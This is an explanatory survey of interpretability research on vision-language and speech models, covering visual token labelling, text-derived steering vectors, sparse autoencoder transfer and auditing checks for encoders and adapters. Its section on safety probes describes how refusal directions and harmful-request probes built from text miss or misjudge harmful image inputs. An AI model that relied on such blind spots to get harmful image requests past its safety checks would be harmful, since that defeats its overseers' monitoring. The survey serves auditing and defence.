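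Counting can fail at a later stage. In *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models*, Pang, Hou and colleagues (2026) trained a very small model to count up to 99 items in text but only up to 49 stones in pictures of Go boards. On boards with 50 to 99 stones, its accuracy fell to zero, although it still counted perfectly in text. A probe could read the correct number from the image representations, and the model could often tell whether a board and a list had the same number of items. But it could not turn the larger visual quantities into the number words it already used for text.

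If the answer stage worked the same way for text and images, the model should have managed this. The swap tests used only small numbers of objects, well within what the models had seen in training, so answer parts that were interchangeable in those tests may not be on unfamiliar inputs. Pang and colleagues found a similar failure in Qwen3-VL 32B, a much larger model.

### Does training on images from the start help?

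The evidence is mixed on whether a model shares more between text and images if it learned from both from the beginning, partly because researchers call different kinds of model "native". Venhoff and colleagues call Gemma 3 native because its language model saw images throughout training. Serra, Ortu and colleagues (2024), in *The Narrow Gate*, reserve the word for models that can also generate images and that use neither a pretrained language model nor an image encoder already matched to text.

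| Model | How it learned from images | Image and text processing |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-MORE | Developers added an encoder to a finished text model | Recognises the subject too late for early recall |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | The same, followed by far more training on images and text | Recalls facts in the same layers for both |
| Gemma 3 12B | Images throughout training, with a pretrained encoder | Recalls facts in the same layers, but with different heads and neurons at the data positions |
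| Chameleon, Emu3 | Images and text from scratch | Keeps image and text representations apart in every layer |

In Chameleon and Emu3, most of the information about an image reaches the text through a single token that marks the end of the image. Blocking the text's access to that token harmed image captions more than blocking access to all the image tokens. In the four other models that Serra and colleagues tested, the information passed through many image tokens, and image and text representations mixed in the late layers. Two of those four can also generate images, so that ability alone does not explain the difference.

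Training on images from the start therefore does not guarantee shared processing, and in the strictest cases it coincided with greater separation. The contrast between LLaVA and Qwen2.5-VL suggests that the amount of training on images matters more than when it begins. But these models also differ in size, data and encoder, and none of the studies varied the training schedule alone.

### Limits of the paired comparison

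Nikankin and colleagues studied only three models, all with 7 to 12 billion parameters and a separate image encoder. Every answer was a single word or number. When an answer had several tokens, they searched for circuits using only the first, so the arithmetic circuits explain only the first digit of the result.

The prompts also had to fit fixed positional templates. For example, names had a set number of tokens, and scene descriptions were exactly 20 tokens long. Circuits for text alone can change with the template, so the overlap between text and image circuits might differ for other wordings. The text and image versions also did not always use the same items. Qwen2-VL's counting data had 1,524 lists but only 383 pictures, and this mismatch could lower the overlap further.

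The order of the prompt also matters. In these prompts the list or picture came before the question, so the model's processing of it could not depend on the question. Song, Lepori and Pavlick (2026), in *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models*, put the question first when prompting Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3. The image representations then encoded which objects were relevant, and steering that signal changed the answers. So when the question comes first, some of the processing that Nikankin and colleagues attribute to the query positions may happen at the data positions, where they found the two modalities least alike.

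## Using tools made for text on images and speech

Many vision-language models contain a language model for which researchers already have tools, such as the logit lens, a labelled sparse autoencoder or a refusal direction. Researchers could save a lot of work if these tools also worked on visual tokens. But models mostly use different heads and neurons to process a written list and a picture, so researchers have to test each tool on images before relying on it.

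### Putting words to visual tokens

The logit lens labels a token by multiplying its activation by the matrix that normally turns the last layer's output into next-token scores. A similar method compares the activation with the vectors that represent vocabulary tokens at the model's input. *LatentLens* (Krojer, Nayak et al., 2026) calls this second method EmbeddingLens and explains why both often give poor labels. Each method compares activations only with vectors from the model's input or output, and a visual token's activation may resemble neither. Both can return only single vocabulary tokens, many of which are word fragments. The logit lens also predicts what comes next instead of what is there, so for an image of the printed word "couch" it suggested "potato".

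LatentLens compares visual tokens with words in context instead:

1. Run about 3 million image captions through the language model, and store the activations of their words at eight layers.
2. Take a visual token's activation and find the five stored activations with the highest cosine similarity to it.
3. Use the words they came from as labels, along with their captions.

For example, a patch showing a clock tower might match "clocks" in the caption "stone tower with gold clocks".

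Krojer and colleagues tested 15 vision-language models. Nine were combinations of three language models (OLMo 7B, Qwen2 7B and Llama 3 8B) with three encoders (CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2), for which they trained only the adapter. The other six were released models from the LLaVA, Qwen and Molmo families, with 7 to 72 billion parameters. GPT-5 judged whether at least one of the five labels fitted the image:

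| Method | What it compares a visual token with | Visual tokens with a fitting label |
|---|---|---|
| LatentLens | Words in captions, at several layers | 68% |
| EmbeddingLens | Vocabulary vectors at the model's input | 32% |
| Logit lens | Vocabulary vectors at the model's output | 24% |

The standard was lenient because only one label in five had to be good, and that label could describe something elsewhere in the image. The same standard applied to all three methods, so their ranking is more reliable than the 68% figure.

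The share of fitting labels in the released models ranged from 86% for Molmo 7B to about 34% for Qwen2.5-VL 32B and LLaVA-NeXT 34B. In November 2026, Krojer and colleagues traced the low scores to the tool rather than the models. A few of its stored activations were the nearest neighbours of most visual tokens, whatever the image showed. The researchers removed these false matches by standardising each coordinate separately for text and images, and the share of fitting labels then stayed at roughly 50% to 80% across all layers.

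Visual tokens entering the first layer were usually most similar to text activations from around layers 8 to 16. They therefore resemble words that the model has already processed in context, which helps explain why comparing them with the vocabulary works poorly. A tool built for text at layer 2 may also not suit visual tokens at that layer. Krojer and colleagues did not test whether the labels are related to the model's answers, so a good label shows what a visual token resembles but not how the model uses it.

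### Where the decoder keeps image information

An attention head computes a key and a value at each position. Later tokens use the keys to decide how much attention to pay to that position, and the value is what they receive from it. Liu, Kamath and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Representations inside the Language Model*, studied the values of visual tokens in three models. They used them directly for six visual tasks, such as outlining an object or finding the same point on two similar objects. The table gives two of the results for LLaVA-OneVision 7B, on a scale of 0 to 100:

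| Source of the representation | Outlining similar objects across images | Matching points between objects |
|---|---|---|
| Original encoder, before multimodal training | 62.0 | 41.6 |
| Encoder and adapter, after multimodal training | 58.4 | 36.9 |
| Best image values in the decoder | 61.6 | 46.1 |

The trained encoder and adapter did worse than the original encoder on all six tasks. The decoder scored higher than the input it received, but still lower than the original encoder on three tasks. It cannot restore details that the adapter did not pass on, so its higher scores must mean that it made the information easier to read. The drop after multimodal training could likewise be partly due to a change in the information's format. The decoder's scores are also slightly inflated, because they come from the best of all its heads and layers.

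The best layer depended on the task. The model's features became better for outlining objects until about layer 15 and then much worse, while they were best for matching points between layers 7 and 10. A researcher who probed only one late layer could therefore wrongly conclude that the model never represented an object's shape.

The decoder also fails to use some of the information it has. One task was to choose which of two pictures had the same art style as a third. The image values alone gave the right answer about 81% of the time, compared with 54% for the full model.

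### How accompanying text changes the image representation

In most of these models, a token can attend only to earlier tokens, so text placed before an image can change the visual tokens but text placed after it cannot. When Liu and colleagues put a correct description of the time and place before photographs of motorways at night, the score for outlining objects rose from 63.4 to 68.2. An unrelated sentence gave 63.2 and a wrong description gave 62.1, so the improvement came from what the text said. Gains on the other tasks were below one point.

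Song and colleagues found that the text not only marked the relevant objects but also changed how strongly the visual tokens represented particular attributes. The instruction to focus on shapes strengthened the representation of each object's shape, and the instruction to focus on colours did the same for colour. They also froze the relevant object's visual tokens from a given layer onwards, so that later layers could not change them. This made Qwen2.5-VL less confident in the right answer, even when the tokens were frozen for only the last few layers.

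The marker for relevance seems fairly general. Song and colleagues computed it from simple coloured shapes, and steering with it also changed the model's answers about photographs. It worked better than random vectors of the same length, although these sometimes succeeded at high strengths, especially when the aim was to make the model overlook an object, which almost any damage to the representation could do. Song and colleagues therefore kept the steering below the strength at which random vectors began to work.

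An audit that uses one fixed prompt can be misleading, because the text before an image can change how the model represents it. Suppose an auditor puts "Describe this image" before every photograph and finds only a faint representation of people's ages. The representation might be much stronger if the text asked for the oldest person. A system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, can have the same effect if it comes before the image. The auditor should repeat the analysis with several different texts before the image, including an irrelevant one, and with no text at all.

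In most models, a question placed after the image does not affect the image tokens. PaliGemma 2, which Gan, Fu and colleagues (2025) used in *Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding in Multimodal Large Language Models*, is an exception because its image and prompt tokens attend to each other.

### Making text features describe images

Researchers have already labelled the features of some sparse autoencoders trained on text. Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, made these labels usable for images by changing how they trained the adapter. They kept the encoder, the language model and the autoencoder fixed, and trained a linear adapter to minimise

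loss = error in predicting the text + autoencoder's error in rebuilding the visual tokens

The second term is small if the visual tokens look like combinations of text features. Kravets and colleagues applied this term at the first five layers, then checked whether any of the three most active features at each layer had a label that fitted the image. With the DINOv2 encoder and Gemma 2 2B, the term roughly tripled the share of matches.

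Even with the constraint, the wrong features may be active, because the autoencoder could rebuild a picture of a cat from features unrelated to cats. Steering is a stronger test. Kravets and colleagues added or subtracted a feature's vector at the patches covering an object, for example to make the model describe a cat as a dog. They scored the results on 100 images from 0 (failure) to 2 (a successful change that left the rest of the description accurate). The average score for replacing objects was 1.46 with the constraint and 0.06 without it. For removing objects, it was 1.43 with the constraint and 0.22 without it.

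How well features located objects depended heavily on the encoder. For each matched feature, Kravets and colleagues checked whether the patch that activated it most was inside the object's bounding box. It was in 93% of cases with DINOv2, 70% with I-JEPA and 20% with CLIP. They attribute the difference to the encoders' training objectives. CLIP learns to match a summary of the whole image with its caption, so a patch of background can come to represent the cat beside it. DINOv2 learns from images alone, with an objective that preserves what is in each patch. The encoders also differ in training data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the objective. With CLIP, an auditor may get the correct label for an object but the wrong location, and replacing objects scored only 0.18 even with the constraint.

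These results show that an adapter can learn to express images in text features, but not that ordinary adapters do so, because the training rewarded this property. Without the constraint, the text autoencoder could rebuild visual tokens well only in the last layers of the Gemma models, and at no layer of Llama 3.1 8B. To use the text labels on a released model, an auditor would have to replace its adapter, which would produce a different model. For example, the constrained adapter raised Llama's accuracy on one set of image questions from 41% to 52%, while the smaller Gemma model did slightly worse on most perception tests.

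The ordinary Llama model's visual tokens may still be meaningful even though the autoencoder failed on them. LatentLens found fitting words for most visual tokens in the closely related Llama 3 8B. A visual token may resemble a word's activation and still have a large image-specific component that an autoencoder trained on text cannot reconstruct.

### Steering images with vectors from text

Such a component need not prevent steering. Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, tested three models that generate both text and images with the same weights: UniAR, Emu3.5 and Liquid. They computed steering vectors from 100 pairs of sentences, such as "a person is happy" and "a person is sad", and from 100 pairs of images edited in the same two ways. They then used each vector on both kinds of output. A judge model compared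 steered and unsteered outputs over a range of strengths. The table gives the success of each carried vector as a share of the success of a vector built from the same kind of data as the output:

| Concept | Text vector used on images | Image vector used on text |
|---|---|---|
| Happy or sad | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Red or blue | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| Young or old | 1.45 | 0.60 |
| Large or small | 1.12 | 0.32 |
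| Left or right | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Average of all eight concepts | 1.04 | 0.68 |

The scores above 1 are weak evidence of transfer, because the image vectors in Emu3.5 and Liquid succeeded on images only about 44% of the time, which is easy for a text vector to beat. A judge that guessed would be right up to half the time. UniAR is better evidence, because its image vectors succeeded 83% of the time and the text vectors recovered 84% of that at the middle layers. The failure for left and right is also weak evidence against transfer, since in most cases the models did not respond well to their own vectors for it either.

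Text and images nevertheless occupied separate regions of the activation space. In UniAR, the average happy image was over ten times as far from the average happy sentence as from the average sad image. One vector can still steer both text and images. For example, if happy and sad sentences lie at (1, 5) and (0, 5), and happy and sad images at (1, −5) and (0, −5), the difference between happy and sad is (1, 0) in both cases. But a classifier that selects activations close to the happy sentences would miss every happy image.

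This cannot be the whole explanation, because text vectors in Emu3.5 still had some effect on images even though they were almost unrelated to the image vectors for every concept except colour.

Gan and colleagues tested models that read images but do not generate them. They computed steering vectors in the original text-only language models, for example by averaging the activations of words about position and subtracting the average for other words in the same sentences. They then added these vectors to the vision-language models built on them, at the text tokens, the image tokens or both. The table gives accuracy on 150 questions about where objects are in a picture:

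| Model | No steering | Text tokens steered | Image tokens steered | Both steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma 2 3B | 76.0% | 83.3% | 78.7% | 81.3% |
| PaliGemma 2 10B | 79.3% | 83.3% | 78.7% | 83.3% |
| Idefics3 8B | 73.3% | 80.0% | 76.7% | 80.7% |

Most of the gain came from steering the text tokens. When Gan and colleagues steered only the image tokens, the models answered four more, one fewer and five more questions correctly, which is weak evidence that the vectors work on image tokens. Steering improved counting by at most five questions. They compared steering with written prompts, not random vectors, and a vector for attributes such as colour also improved answers about position, so some of the benefit may not be specific to the concept.

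Two other results from Gan and colleagues are more encouraging. Adding a text feature for "red" to the image tokens of a yellow-orange picture made PaliGemma 2 call it orange and then, at higher strengths, red. On a separate set of counting questions, steering with the previously chosen layer and strength raised Idefics3's accuracy from 60% to 94%, though steering this way slightly lowered PaliGemma 2 3B's accuracy on one of the other new datasets.

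### Why safety probes need recalibrating

A probe's threshold can fail on images even if its direction carries over, because adding an image can shift every activation along that direction. Suppose harmless text scores 0 on average, harmful text scores 1, and the probe flags anything above 0.5. If adding an image raises every score by 0.8, the probe will flag harmless pictures too.

In *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026) computed refusal directions from text and used them to strengthen refusal in Qwen3-VL 8B, Gemma 3 4B and InternVL 3.5 8B. At most layers, this made the models refuse unsafe images more often than safe ones, so the directions carried over to images. But at layer 10 of Gemma, it also made the model refuse 96% of safe images. The model's representations of safe and unsafe images both lay far towards refusal there, apparently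 because a component shared by all images shifted them that way.

To estimate this component, D'Incà and colleagues ran the models on plain images in random colours and averaged the activations. Subtracting the average improved the separation between safe and unsafe images in all three models. The correction needs no harmful images, which are hard to collect.

Tools made for text can also make the opposite error and miss harmful requests about images. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) measured requests to locate something in an image on a scale where average harmless text scores 0 and average harmful text scores 1. Harmful requests scored only 0.08 in VisionReasoner-7B and 0.23 in Qwen3-VL 8B, so a threshold of 0.5 would have missed most of them. Safety training raised these scores to 0.49 and 0.56, while the scores for harmless requests rose only to 0.11 and 0.25.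 Even after this training, a threshold below 0.5 would better separate harmful requests from harmless ones.

Other studies also found that image inputs often fail to trigger the processing that makes models refuse harmful text. *Security Tensors as a Cross-Modal Bridge* (2025) reports that the layers of Llama 3.2 11B Vision that distinguish harmful from harmless text did not distinguish harmful from harmless images. *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a direction related to harmful text could restore refusal for risky combinations of image and text. At some layers, it affected risky inputs more than harmless ones. But the direction came from comparing harmful text with the kind of image input that the model had failed to refuse, so the result does not show that text data alone would have been enough.

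In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for individual neurons that drive refusal in ten vision-language models. In every model, they found a small set of neurons that drive refusal of harmful text, but few or none that do so for harmful images. The models did refuse some harmful images, so they must represent visual harm. Li and colleagues conclude that this representation is spread over many more dimensions. An auditor who studied only the neurons found with text could describe how a model refuses typed requests and still know little about how it handles images.

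### Steering speech models

In *Steering Speech-Language Models*, Baroudi, Labrak and colleagues (2026) steered two models that accept speech, Qwen2-Audio and Phi-4-Multimodal. To find a direction for transcription, they gave a model the same recordings with different written instructions. They averaged the activations for instructions to transcribe and subtracted the average for other instructions, such as to summarise. Because the recordings were the same, the difference should mainly reflect the task.

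They added this direction to the activations of Qwen2-Audio at one layer, and compared it with a random vector of the same length at the same layer. The table gives the word error rate on read English speech, the number of wrong, missing and extra words as a share of the words in the correct transcript. It can exceed 100% if the model adds enough extra words:

| Steering | Without a written instruction | With a written instruction |
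|---|---|---|
| None | 239.9% | 4.18% |
| Random vector | 196.7% | 4.31% |
| Transcription direction | 8.35% | 3.75% |

Comparison with a random vector shows that the effect is specific to the transcription direction. Without an instruction to transcribe, the random vector did not help. With one, it made the transcripts slightly worse, while the transcription direction made them slightly better. The direction also reduced the differences in results between three wordings of the instruction by more than half.

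Steering both the audio and text tokens worked better than steering the text tokens alone. With no instruction, the error rate was 8.35% instead of 14.90%. Steering the audio tokens therefore did not destroy the recording's content, which had been a concern.

Baroudi and colleagues computed the transcription direction from recordings, so it is not purely a text tool. They computed a second direction, meant to make the models write in the right alphabet, from text alone, using 30 written English sentences that the model translated into the target language. Adding this direction to the transcription direction and a written instruction lowered the character error rate for Russian speech in Phi-4 from 91.4% to 62.2%, and for Arabic in Qwen2-Audio from 45.9% to 40.5%. But it hardly changed the result for Russian in Qwen2-Audio and made Arabic in Phi-4 slightly worse. They reported a random-vector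 control for the transcription direction but not for this one, so there is weaker evidence that the text-derived direction's effect on speech is specific to that direction.

Steering did not fully replace instructions either. When steered without an instruction, the models often transcribed a recording correctly but then kept generating text. Phi-4 also described sounds less accurately with steering alone than with an instruction alone.

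### What a text-only audit leaves out

Typed prompts do not pass through the encoder or the adapter, and they produce no visual tokens. An audit that uses only text therefore gives no information about these parts, however thoroughly it examines the language model. The studies above suggest a check for each:

| Part | What can go wrong | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder | It drops details or represents an object at the wrong patch | Train a probe on its output for the property of interest, and test whether the signal comes from the right part of the image |
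| Adapter | It loses information or shifts all images along a text-derived direction | Train the same kind of probe on the adapter's output, and measure where plain coloured images fall along the direction |
| Visual tokens | Their content changes with the layer and the preceding text, and the model may not use it | Label them at several layers and with several preceding texts, then alter them and see whether the answer changes |

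Auditors can use these checks to find where a failure begins. Suppose a model fails to respond to warning signs in photographs. If a probe detects the signs in the encoder's output but not in the adapter's, the adapter is the likely cause. If probes detect the signs in both outputs and in the visual tokens throughout the decoder, the model has the information but does not act on it. Replacing the adapter or retraining the encoder can change these results, so auditors need to repeat the checks after either update, even if the language model stays the same.
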